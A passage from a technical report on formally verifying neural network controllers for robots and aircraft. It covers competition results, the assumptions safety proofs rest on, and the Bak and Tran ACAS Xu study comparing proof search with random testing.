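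The spacecraft can also start close to its speed limit. At the worst corner of the starting set, it is 70 metres away along each axis and moving at 0.28 metres per second along each. Its speed there is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2% would prevent a proof. JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of starting velocities. For the full range, simulations suggest the controller is safe, but engineers have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

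Most of the problems have no disturbances after the start, and the tools simplified some of the problems that do. One problem is a version of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested. The pilot can respond to many of its instructions with any of three accelerations, and the specification covers every sequence of choices. The tools covered only a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration and one who always chooses the worst. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that always choosing the middle acceleration is safe and found a near mid-air collision when the pilot always chooses the worst.

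The immrax results are hard to compare with those of the other three tools because immrax assumes that the controller updates its output continuously, not at fixed intervals. On a single-pendulum problem, the other three proved that the controller met its specification, while immrax found a rollout that violated it. Both results can be correct because they apply to different closed-loop systems.

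When a controller was unsafe, the tools found the failure by simulation. CORA simulates random rollouts before it attempts a proof, and CROWN-Reach includes a falsifier based on sampling. JuliaReach simulates from a single starting point chosen by its developers. CORA and JuliaReach then enclose the failing rollout in reachable sets, because numerical errors in an ordinary simulation could produce a false failure. In an airplane problem with 12 state variables, JuliaReach started with every uncertain variable at its highest value and found a failure within seven control steps. These failures were easy to find, so they are weak evidence of how well the tools would handle a one-in-a-million failure.

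Progress since the previous year was modest. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, applied five tools to the same 12 problems, which had also appeared in 2024. NNV did not take part in 2026, and the verdicts of the other four tools were essentially unchanged. JuliaReach became faster on several problems, for example cutting the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Some of this gain only made up for lost speed, because its developers had rewritten code that updates to the Julia compiler had slowed.

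### Training controllers that are easier to verify

The navigation problem shows how much the difficulty of verification depends on training. A robot starts near one corner of a room and has six seconds to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. The problem has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network using one state at a time. The other learned from sets of states, so each adjustment accounted for everything the network might do across a small region.

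Set-based training cut the time CORA took to verify the controller from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds. CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly to verify the standard controller, and JuliaReach could not verify it. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller but only 25 for the one trained with sets.

Shen and Chou train for verifiability more directly, by making the size of the reachable set part of the training objective:

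$$\text{loss} = \text{tracking error} + \lambda \log(1 + V),$$

where $V$ adds up the widths of the set over all state variables and time steps, and $\lambda$ determines how much the size matters. Their reachability calculation is differentiable, so the training program can work out how each weight affects $V$ and adjust the weights to shrink it. The logarithm keeps very large sets from dominating the training.

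Early in training, the reachable sets can be so large that the gradients are useless. Shen and Chou therefore begin with single-step rollouts and gradually lengthen them. On 1,000 random starting sets, the trained networks had much smaller reachable sets than ordinary networks and performed only slightly worse.

Training a controller to be easier to verify doesn't help a developer who has to assess a finished one, because the proof would apply only to the retrained version.

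### Robots with more state variables

Shen and Chou also calculated reachable sets for a much larger system, a swarm of six simulated quadrotors with 72 state variables. A spring-like force pulled each quadrotor toward the centre of the swarm. The quadrotors' starting positions and velocities were uncertain by ±0.05, and the calculation covered two seconds of flight in 100 steps of 0.02 seconds.

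The calculation took 0.20 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor. The number of coefficients in each set grows with the square of the number of state variables, so 72 variables need about 36 times as much memory as 12, while a grid would grow exponentially. The sets were also fairly tight, averaging 1.37 times the width of the range that 100,000 sampled rollouts covered in the position variables.

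However, Shen and Chou only calculated where the swarm could go under known equations of motion, the part of the problem that parallel hardware handles well. They describe no neural controller for the swarm and test no safety specification, so the experiment did not verify a 72-dimensional robot with a neural network controller. The controllers they trained for other tasks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, about the same size as those in the competition.

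Longer rollouts remained difficult. For a single quadrotor with a neural controller, the typical computed reachable set had 1.9 times the volume of the set estimated by sampling at the original rollout length. When rollouts were five times as long, the ratio rose to 18.6. These ratios exclude rollouts for which the calculation returned an infinitely large set, which eventually happened in 42% of cases. Splitting the starting orientation into eight parts reduced that share to 24% and the ratio for the longer rollouts to 6.2.

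The walking robot would be harder still. It has 36 state variables, takes 500 control steps and receives a new push at each one. Its feet also make and break contact with the ground, and Shen and Chou list systems with many contacts among those their method still struggles with. Whenever the verifier can't determine whether a foot has landed, it has to cover both cases, and the robot's motion differs sharply between them. The network may not be the main obstacle, since it has only two hidden layers.

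### Controllers that use images

A controller that reads a camera image has thousands of inputs, but they depend on far fewer facts about the world. If an arm could be at any angle between 40 and 45 degrees, each pixel near its edge could show either arm or background. The dependency problem recurs here with thousands of variables, because a verifier that gives each of these pixels an independent range must also cover images with no arm, half an arm or several arms.

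Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, avoid most of these impossible images by describing how the image depends on the robot's state. They divide the scene into objects, such as the two links of an arm, and mark each object's pixels with a mask. The state determines how each object rotates and shifts, so their program can calculate linear bounds on every pixel as a function of the angles and positions.

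The program then combines the objects into one image. With a single object in front of a background, each pixel has the value

$$Y = (1 - \alpha)\, Y_{\text{background}} + \alpha\, Y_{\text{object}},$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 where the object covers the pixel and 0 where it doesn't. CROWN carries the bounds through this formula and the controller, and the range of possible actions gives a bound on the robot's next state. The whole calculation is sound as long as the description of the image is correct.

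Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum and moving a two-link arm called Acrobot. The controllers were six-layer networks that read colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers. Bounding the Acrobot image took 2.3 seconds at 10 by 10 pixels and 26 seconds at 100 by 100, about 11 times as long for 100 times as many pixels.

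The method produced useful reachable sets for several time steps, after which the sets became looser, especially for the angle of Acrobot's second link. This is a short horizon compared with the 500 steps of the walking task. Higher image resolutions also tended to give looser sets, but each resolution had its own controller, so the cause could be either the images or the controllers' behavior.

The method also needs an exact rule for turning states into images. A simulator with simple graphics provides one, but a real camera also records shadows, reflections and objects that nobody modelled. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that a real robot would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality. Other researchers have trained generative models to produce the images, but the true images may lie outside the set the verifier checks. Lin and colleagues avoid modelling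 the images by treating vision errors as a disturbance, but their proof then depends on the measured error limits.

### Very large controllers

Many current robot controllers are far larger than any in the competition. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, often have billions of weights. A model with 3 billion weights is roughly 44,000 times as large as the docking controller, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 68,000 weights.

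A controller's architecture, as well as its size, can make it hard to verify. Manganaris and colleagues note that many verification tools accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, often with ReLU-like neurons, while the best robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. They cite early attempts to extend reachability analysis to more complex networks, but describe large controllers as a bottleneck for many verification methods.

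The outputs of a transformer are hard to bound partly because it multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x \cdot x$ lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as independent gets −1 to 1. A transformer contains many such products in every layer, and overestimates in one layer widen the ranges in the next.

A diffusion controller starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of movements by running its network several times. If it makes ten passes for each decision and 50 decisions in a rollout, the verifier has to bound 500 passes. The noise is also an input, and Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the verifier has to cover a limited range and leave out the rare values beyond it.

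Even if a verifier could handle a household robot's network, it would need a description of every image the cameras might produce. Although Estornell and colleagues could write such a description for a cart and a pole, nobody can write one for every kitchen where a robot might work. Engineers can instead verify a smaller controller that carries out the large model's plans.

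## What does a safety proof assume?

In the corridor example, a barrier function proved that the robot never hits a wall, even if someone pushes it by up to 0.6 metres at every step. The walls are 1.3 metres from the line, and the robot starts within 1 metre of it. The proof relies on the equation $x' = 0.5x + w$, where $w$ is the push. This equation describes a robot that steers at full strength, measures its position exactly and applies each correction immediately, none of which a real robot does perfectly.

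### Wear, delay and contact

Suppose the wheels wear down and each correction moves the robot 20% less than it should. The equation becomes $x' = 0.6x + w$, and four 0.6-metre pushes in the same direction put the robot 0.6, 0.96, 1.18 and 1.31 metres from the line, so it hits the wall on the fourth push. A delay is worse. If each correction instead responds to the robot's position one step earlier, three pushes move it to 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5 metres.

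Small errors can also combine. With 5% weaker steering, the worst pushes move the robot at most 1.26 metres from the line. With full steering but a 5-centimetre error in the measured position, they move it at most 1.25 metres. With both faults, the robot can reach the wall.

An engineer can include such faults in the model, for instance by letting the steering strength take any value between 95% and 100%. The proof then covers the whole range. But if the range extends down to 90%, no proof exists, because the robot can hit the wall at that strength.

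Assumptions about contact with the ground can fail more abruptly. The feet of a 50-kilogram walking robot press on the floor with about 490 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.6, they can resist a steady sideways push of up to 294 newtons before they slip. On wet ice, where the coefficient can be 0.1, they slip at 49 newtons. A proof that assumes the feet stay in place under 100-newton pushes would therefore not apply on the ice, even if it were correct for the first floor.

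Standard test problems often simplify the physics. Sasaki and colleagues give the single pendulum in ARCH-COMP 2026 no friction at its joint and set gravity to 1, about a tenth of Earth's value if the units are metres and seconds. This is reasonable for comparing tools, but a safety proof for this model does not show that a real pendulum is safe.

Sometimes the model of the robot is itself a neural network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which verification tools must prove that a controller stabilises a simplified quadrotor. The problem's designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them, so that the tools would not have to handle sines and cosines. A proof therefore applies to the network, and to extend it to the original equations, an engineer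 would need a bound on how far the network's output can differ from theirs. The verifier could treat that difference as another disturbance.

### Disturbances and sensors

All four tools in ARCH-COMP 2026 proved that a cruise controller keeps a safe distance when the car in front brakes with a commanded deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Cars can brake about four times as hard on a dry road, and the proofs do not cover that case.

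A safety proof makes assumptions about how a disturbance can vary over time, as well as how large it can be. In another of the competition's problems, the acceleration of a simulated car can be wrong by up to 0.0001. JuliaReach modelled this error as an unknown constant, so its proof covers every constant error within the limit but not one that changes during the rollout. The error is too small for this difference to matter much. For the walking robot, however, a proof that covered only constant pushes would leave out every attack that depends on timing.

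The competition's controllers also receive the exact state of the system, which no real sensor provides. In one VNN-COMP problem, an aircraft taxis by camera, and a network stands in for the camera by generating an image from the aircraft's position and heading. The network has two other inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8, that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof covers only the images the network can generate within those limits, so if none of them shows a puddle reflecting the sky, the proof doesn't cover that case.

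Another VNN-COMP problem, MetaRoom, tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves slightly. Its designers calculated the images from a dense three-dimensional scan of the room, so they are more realistic than invented pixel noise. But the camera moves by only about 0.01 millimetres, or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. A moving robot's vibration would shake a camera much more than that.

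### One pendulum, two verdicts

In the single-pendulum problem, the pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright and may be moving away at up to 0.2 radians per second. The controller has half a second to bring it within 1 radian of upright. It then has to keep the angle between 0 and 1 radian for another half second.

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller meets this specification if it reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its torque constant in between. immrax found a violation when the same network adjusts the torque continuously. In that case, a pendulum that started at the largest angle and speed was still more than 1 radian from upright after half a second.

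A controller can do worse when it reacts faster, as the corridor robot shows. From 1 metre away, the robot calculates a correction of 0.5 metres, holds it for the whole step and ends up 0.5 metres from the line. If it updated the correction continuously, the correction would shrink as the robot approached the line, and after the same time the robot would still be $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$ metres away. A specification that required it to be within 0.55 metres would hold in the stepwise model and fail in the continuous one. Something similar probably happens to the pendulum, because a torque chosen at a large angle keeps acting as the angle shrinks.

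With a stronger controller, the opposite can happen. If the corridor robot's correction were 2.5 times its distance from the line, holding it for a full step would carry the robot from 1 metre on one side to 1.5 metres on the other, then to 2.25 metres on the first side. With continuous updates, it would settle on the line. Neither model of timing is always the cautious choice, so a proof that assumes one does not establish safety under the other. A real computer may match neither model, since it takes time to run the network and sometimes misses a deadline.

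Approximating the physics in discrete steps causes a separate error. Sasaki and colleagues also define discrete-time versions of their problems, using forward Euler integration, which assumes that the state changes at a constant rate during each step:

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))\,\Delta t.$$

Near upright and without torque, the pendulum's fastest-growing deviation becomes 4.1 times as large in one second. Approximating that second with twenty Euler steps of 0.05 seconds gives a factor of only 3.9. A safety proof about the Euler version could therefore hold even though the actual pendulum falls slightly too far. Verifiers that build flowpipes avoid this error by bounding the continuous motion between control steps.

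### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds almost every result. Suppose the corridor controller's hidden neuron computes $-0.5x + 16{,}777{,}216$, and its output layer then subtracts 16,777,216. In exact arithmetic, the correction is still $-0.5x$, so the proof that the robot never hits a wall still applies.

Single-precision numbers, which many networks use, have only 24 binary digits. Since 16,777,216 is $2^{24}$, the computer can store only whole numbers near it. Any correction of less than half a metre is lost to rounding, so the controller returns zero. A robot that starts 0.9 metres from the line then doesn't steer, and a single push of 0.6 metres sends it into the wall.

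Rounding errors in trained networks are usually tiny, and they matter most when a network only just meets its specification. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that someone could exploit these errors deliberately. They took an ordinary trained network and searched for inputs that violated a property a complete verifier had reported as proved. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

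A verifier can handle rounding in its own calculations by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but it must allow separately for rounding in the network on the robot. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that even verifiers known as sound usually bound the full-precision network, not the one in use. The order of operations also affects the result. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. The weights alone therefore don't determine exactly what the robot's processor will calculate.

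Accounting for rounding errors can conflict with speed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the tool PyRAT as running without a graphics processor, and PyRAT's developers describe its calculations as sound under floating-point arithmetic. In 2026, PyRAT competed on a machine with a graphics processor, and its developers claimed floating-point soundness only for calculations on the main processor.

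Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such problems, with 15 minutes for each. Most verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. CBMC reported 121 failures that did not exist. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten unsafe programs safe.

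### Can the verifier itself be wrong?

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain bugs. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools still had at least one result that the organisers listed as incorrect or as missing a valid counterexample.

Some of the 1,135 listed results were not false proofs. The tool Agate accounts for 955 of them, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it returned. Another tool, SobolBox, sometimes declares a network safe based on sampling, which its developer describes as unsound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one listed result and 3,164 correct ones. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no listed results. Its developers built it over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

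However, the organisers usually don't know the right answer beforehand, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The list may therefore omit some. Two sets of problems address this. One encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, 50 with a solution and 50 without, so the correct verdicts are known. The other contains counterexamples that standard searches struggle to find, which can expose a tool that declares a network safe too readily.

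Even a counterexample can be disputed. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only within a small numerical tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the stated conditions exactly. If the network's output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

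Engineers can check a counterexample by running the network once, but the verifier has to record its steps for them to check a proof. For the corridor robot's braking level, the record could contain CROWN's upper lines for the two neurons, $0.5x + 0.5$ and $-0.5x + 0.5$. A second program, the proof checker, confirms that both lines are valid and adds them to get an upper bound of 1. For a proof by branch and bound, it also has to confirm that the cases cover every input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that engineers then have to trust only the proof checker, which is simpler than the verifier.

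Few verifiers produce such records. According to *PICID* (2025), only one proof checker for neural networks has itself been formally verified, and it lacks optimisations that verifiers need for larger networks. Proof size is another obstacle, though *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced it by 37% to 82% on average by removing unnecessary steps. Ladner and colleagues still describe mandatory proofs of safety as a longer-term goal for the competition. A proof checker can only confirm that the conclusion follows from the model, so it would not detect worn wheels or a wet floor.

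### Is the specification right?

O'Kelly and colleagues argue that formal verification fails for self-driving cars because a proof must start from a definition of correct driving, and nobody can write one. They describe a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether this is correct depends on how much it endangers people nearby, and each exception added to the rules would need its own exceptions. A rule against all collisions doesn't work either, because another driver can hit even a well-driven car. Excluding crashes that aren't the car's fault would require rules about blame, and people disagree about those.

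Their approach estimates how often the time to collision falls below a threshold. This doesn't require a complete definition of correct driving, but the choice of measure is still a judgement. The measure ignores traffic violations, so running a red light counts as safe whenever nobody is near.

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by proving something narrower. The cruise-control problem in ARCH-COMP, for example, only requires that for five seconds the car stay at least 10 metres, plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds, behind the car in front. At the starting speed of 30 metres per second, that is about 52 metres, and the starting gap is between 79 and 100 metres. Similarly, an engineer could try to prove that a delivery robot moving below a certain speed never hits a stationary obstacle that its sensors have detected. Such properties leave out most of what people want from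 a vehicle, but they are useful and precise enough to prove.

A narrow specification can still be wrong or incomplete. For example, a car that never moves satisfies a requirement to avoid hitting stationary obstacles, even though it never reaches its destination. Wan and colleagues describe the same weakness in manipulation tests, where a robot can satisfy the formal success condition exactly and still fail the task.

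The problem description can also contain plain mistakes. In Sasaki and colleagues' description of the aircraft collision avoidance problem, one instruction is to descend at 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. The intended unit is presumably feet per minute. In the text, the time until the aircraft meet falls by one each second, but the equation adds one. These errors may exist only in the written description, but anyone who programmed it literally would verify the wrong encounter, and the proof would not reveal the mistake. Sasaki and colleagues note that the competition still describes its specifications in plain text and suggest that a standard format would help.

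### What simulation and hardware tests avoid

Simulation shares some of these problems. If the model's wheels are stronger than the real ones, a simulated rollout will be as misleading as a proof that uses the same model. But a simulator only has to calculate one rollout at a time, so it can include effects that are too complicated for a verifier.

| Source of error | In simulation | In a hardware test |
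|---|---|---|
| Contact, friction and wear | Approximate equations with estimated values | Real, but only for the surfaces and parts in the test |
| Disturbances | Only those the tester included | Real, but the worst may be rare or too dangerous to apply |
| Sensors | Simulated images and noise | Real, but only in the scenes and lighting of the test |
| Specification | Can be wrong, but easy to check from the exact state | Can be wrong, and someone has to measure whether the robot met it |
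| Timing | Accurate if the real software runs at its real speed | Real |
| Rounding | Accurate if the deployed program runs on the same hardware | Real |

A verifier that analyses only the steering network would miss a fault in the program that passes camera images to it. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that complex systems often fail where components meet, so testing each part separately is not enough. They treated the complete driving system as a black box and used a simulator to supply its camera images and laser measurements.

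Errors in a simulator can make a controller look better or worse than it is. The simulator in the evaluation that Abuelsamen cites was far too pessimistic. Wan and colleagues warn that when a learned world model generates the rollouts, the video may show a robot completing a task that it would fail in reality. Shi and colleagues found that their attack on the ANYmal's orientation estimate had the same effect in simulation and in reality. This doesn't validate the simulated forces, which they left out of the real test.

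A hardware test needs no model of the robot, but it needs a reliable way to recognise failure. Wan and colleagues note that a simulator provides the exact position of every object, while a real set-up has to estimate it from sensors. Hardware tests also cover few conditions. Fifty trials without a failure on a dry floor with new wheels provide no bound on the failure probability of the same robot on a wet floor a year later.

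## What happened when both were applied to the same controller?

Few studies have tried both a proof and a large random test on the same controller under the same assumptions. Bak and Tran (2022) did so in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, for a set of neural networks that steer an unmanned aircraft away from other traffic.

### Forty-five networks and one intruder

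ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The networks in the study output instructions for the aircraft to turn, whereas the prototypes that Lee and colleagues tested with adaptive stress testing output instructions for pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu's designers calculated a very large table of advice, which researchers later compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. These networks come from an early prototype, so the results may not apply to later versions.

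Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Its inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five commands: no turn, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The previous command and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

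To make the problem as easy as they could, Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, a controlled aircraft (the ownship) that obeys each command immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A real system would also have to cope with noise, delays and turning intruders, but it should at least be safe without them. Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, just outside the networks' range. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. A failure is again a near mid-air collision, though here the 500-foot horizontal limit applies only when the aircraft are at the same altitude.

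### Rounding the state and working backward

Bak and Tran's method, state quantisation with backward reachability, rounds the state to a grid before each network runs. Each network then gives the same command for every state in a grid cell, so running it once per cell is enough to find that command.

Suppose a program rounds the corridor robot's position to the middle of a 20-centimetre cell. When the robot is anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 metres from the line, the network receives 1.0 and returns a correction of −0.5. To hit the wall at 1.3 metres after that correction, the robot would have to start at least 1.8 metres from the line, where the network never gives that correction. The other cells in the corridor lead to the same contradiction, so without pushes the robot can't reach the wall.

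For the aircraft, the program starts from every possible collision and works backward one second at a time. While the ownship follows a fixed turn command $c$, the motion is linear in the positions and velocities of the two aircraft. If $s_t$ contains these values and the matrix $A_c$ describes the motion under command $c$, then

$$s_{t-1} = e^{-A_c}\, s_t.$$

The program applies this formula to a whole set of states. It finds the grid cells that the earlier set touches, runs the network for each, and keeps only the cells where the network gives command $c$. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. If the aircraft are that far apart, it has found an encounter that has a valid start and ends in a collision.

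That collision may exist only because of the rounding, so the program replays it on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft avoid each other in the replay, the program makes the grid finer and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either finds a real collision or proves the rounded system safe.

The method does not need to bound the output of any neuron, so it works for networks of any size or architecture. But like other grid methods, it is practical only when there are few state variables.

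### Real collisions and a safety proof

The first attempt covered all permitted speeds, with grid cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This divided the possible collisions into

$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

pieces. The factors count positions, ownship speeds, intruder speeds, headings, previous commands, and whether the vertical separation is changing. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replays confirmed that the original networks had real collisions too.

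In one of them, the ownship flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this.

In another, the networks caused the collision. The intruder approached from behind and, going by the published starting positions and speeds, would have passed about 4,300 feet away if neither aircraft had turned. The networks turned the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the two came within 254 feet. Developers often judge such systems by comparing the number of collisions with and without them. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause some new collisions.

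Because many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, they next limited the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With cells of 250 feet and 50 feet per second, the program proved the rounded system safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. A finer grid then led to a real collision at 964.1 feet per second. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, just inside the 500-foot limit.

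Another search looked for collisions with slow intruders and found one at 390.1 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the intruder's direction crossed the line directly behind the ownship, so the angle the network received jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision, because the two angles are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

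Bak and Tran also compared their method with an earlier proof for HCAS, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes as an open-source proof of concept inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. The earlier proof fixed both speeds and took 227 processor-hours. With the same speeds, they proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, after rounding, in 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, or at most about two processor-hours.

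### 300 million random encounters

For comparison, Bak and Tran simulated random encounters with the original networks, using the same ideal assumptions. They drew the starting distance from a narrow band just outside the networks' range, and the speeds and angles uniformly from their full ranges. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with their vertical separation changing.

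| | Level flight | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Approximate failure probability | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Fastest ownship in a failing simulation | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision from the proof search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

In level flight, a single batch would almost certainly include a failure, but with changing vertical separation, about 93% of batches would include none.

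The failures that random testing did find were much alike. In the level-flight failures, the ownship averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. (One sentence in the paper describes the intruder as the slow one, which contradicts these figures.) None of the 150 million level-flight simulations produced a collision in which the ownship flew faster than 452.3 feet per second, although collisions exist at almost twice that ownship speed.

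Random testing also missed the collisions with slow intruders. Bak and Tran give 927.6 feet per second as the lowest intruder speed in any failing level-flight simulation. That doesn't fit their reported standard deviation of 147.5. If all the speeds lay between 927.6 and 1,200 with a mean of 998, the standard deviation could be at most 119, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The gap to 390.1 feet per second is still large, and it may matter more in practice than the gap in ownship speed. In the collision at 390.1 feet per second, the intruder was flying at 266 miles per hour and the ownship at 76. Both are ordinary speeds for aircraft, while the mean of 998 feet per second is close to the speed of sound.

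### How far the comparison goes

The simulations had less guidance than the proof search. The proof search found the collision at 964.1 feet per second after Bak and Tran had limited it to ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000. Only one random simulation in 22 had an ownship speed in that range. A fairer test would have run all 150 million simulations in that range, or used a guided search that favoured fast ownships. Bak and Tran did not try falsification or adaptive stress testing on these networks, so their results show only that the proof search beat uniform random sampling.

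The simulation times are not reported. In level flight, random testing needs about 88,000 encounters per collision, and the networks are so small that the same server could probably run that many within minutes. The proof search was therefore hardly needed just to learn whether the networks could fail in level flight. Its advantage is much clearer when vertical separation changes, because random testing then needs 21 million encounters per collision.

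The problem also suits the method unusually well. Five numbers describe the relative position, heading and speeds of the aircraft, and the two speeds never change. Nothing disturbs the encounter after it starts. The same method would need far too many cells to cover the walking robot.

The safety proof covers only the rounded system, so the original networks might still cause a collision at 1,000 feet per second or more. A developer could make the proof apply to the controller in use by building the rounding into the aircraft's software. Bak and Tran suggest this could make certification easier while slightly reducing performance. The proof would still cover only speeds of 680 to 820 miles per hour, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast.

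Both the proof and the simulations check for collisions only once a second. The danger zone is 1,000 feet wide, and two aircraft flying head-on can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, so one could cross the other's danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time, but their proof doesn't include this.

None of these results gives the failure probability in real traffic, because real encounters don't have uniformly distributed speeds and angles. An earlier evaluation that Bak and Tran cite simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about one in 10,000. It could not show whether the noise or the networks caused them. Bak and Tran showed that the networks can cause collisions even with perfect sensors, but not how often.

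### Guided search against a verifier

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues measured how much a simple guided search missed on 780 controllers for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot.

Each controller takes in readings from seven laser distance sensors and the direction and distance of the target. It has two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and it can make the robot move forward or turn left or right. Amir and colleagues trained 260 controllers with each of three algorithms, keeping only those that reached the target in at least 96% of training attempts.

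They asked whether any sensor readings would make a controller drive into an obstacle when it could have turned away. They checked this separately for obstacles straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right, for a total of 2,340 checks. The complete verifier Marabou usually answered within seconds. The guided search started from the middle of the permitted readings and followed the gradient toward readings that would make the controller move forward.

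| Training algorithm | Checks | Violations found by gradient search | Violations found by verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 780 | 405 | 765 |
| Reinforce | 780 | 671 | 761 |
| PPO | 780 | 345 | 600 |
| Total | 2,340 | 1,421 | 2,126 |

In 919 checks, the gradient search found no violation, but the verifier found one in 705 of them. The controller was therefore safe in only 23% of the checks where the search found nothing. The search also made Reinforce look much worse than DDQN, although the verifier found almost the same number of violations for both algorithms.

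However, this search was weak. It ran for 40 iterations from one starting point and changed each input by 0.01 per iteration, so no input could move by more than 0.4. The input for the target's direction ranges from 0 to 1, so a search that starts at 0.5 cannot reach values below 0.1 or above 0.9. Larger steps and random restarts would probably have found more violations. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) tried a stronger gradient attack on one group of networks wherever a weaker one had failed, and still found that verification had the advantage.

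The collision checks cover only one decision at a time. Amir and colleagues also used the verifier to look for endless loops, in which the robot keeps turning without ever moving forward. Loops of two steps usually took minutes to check and loops of twelve steps took hours. Almost 10% of all verification queries reached the 12-hour time limit, all of them involving twelve-step loops. The researchers considered the gradient search unable to handle loops and did not run it on them. Only two of the 780 controllers passed every collision and loop check.

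The results were closer in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which searches for failures in neural networks built from recorded data. The verifier nnenum found counterexamples faster than the best gradient attack in most cases, but the paper doesn't conclude that either approach is better in general. The reported times exclude building the networks.

### One counterexample or many

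Verifiers often return a single counterexample. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) introduces a method for counting counterexamples, and tests it on a rule for the ACAS Xu networks. The rule requires that when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship, the score for "clear of conflict", the command not to turn, is never the highest. In 34 of the 45 networks, at least one input breaks this rule.

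For one of these networks, the paper's counting method proved that at least 2.35% of inputs break the rule. Random testing would need at most about 43 tries on average to find such an input, so it works well here. But the rule covers only a single output, and breaking it doesn't necessarily lead to a collision.

Some verifiers can return every counterexample. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from rules already proved safe for aircraft in any encounter the rules cover. It checks whether a network ever gives a command that those rules forbid. For networks that command climbs and descents, this took 47 to 300 seconds and produced either a proof or a complete list of violations. Because the rules already account for the aircraft's motion, the proof holds over any length of time.

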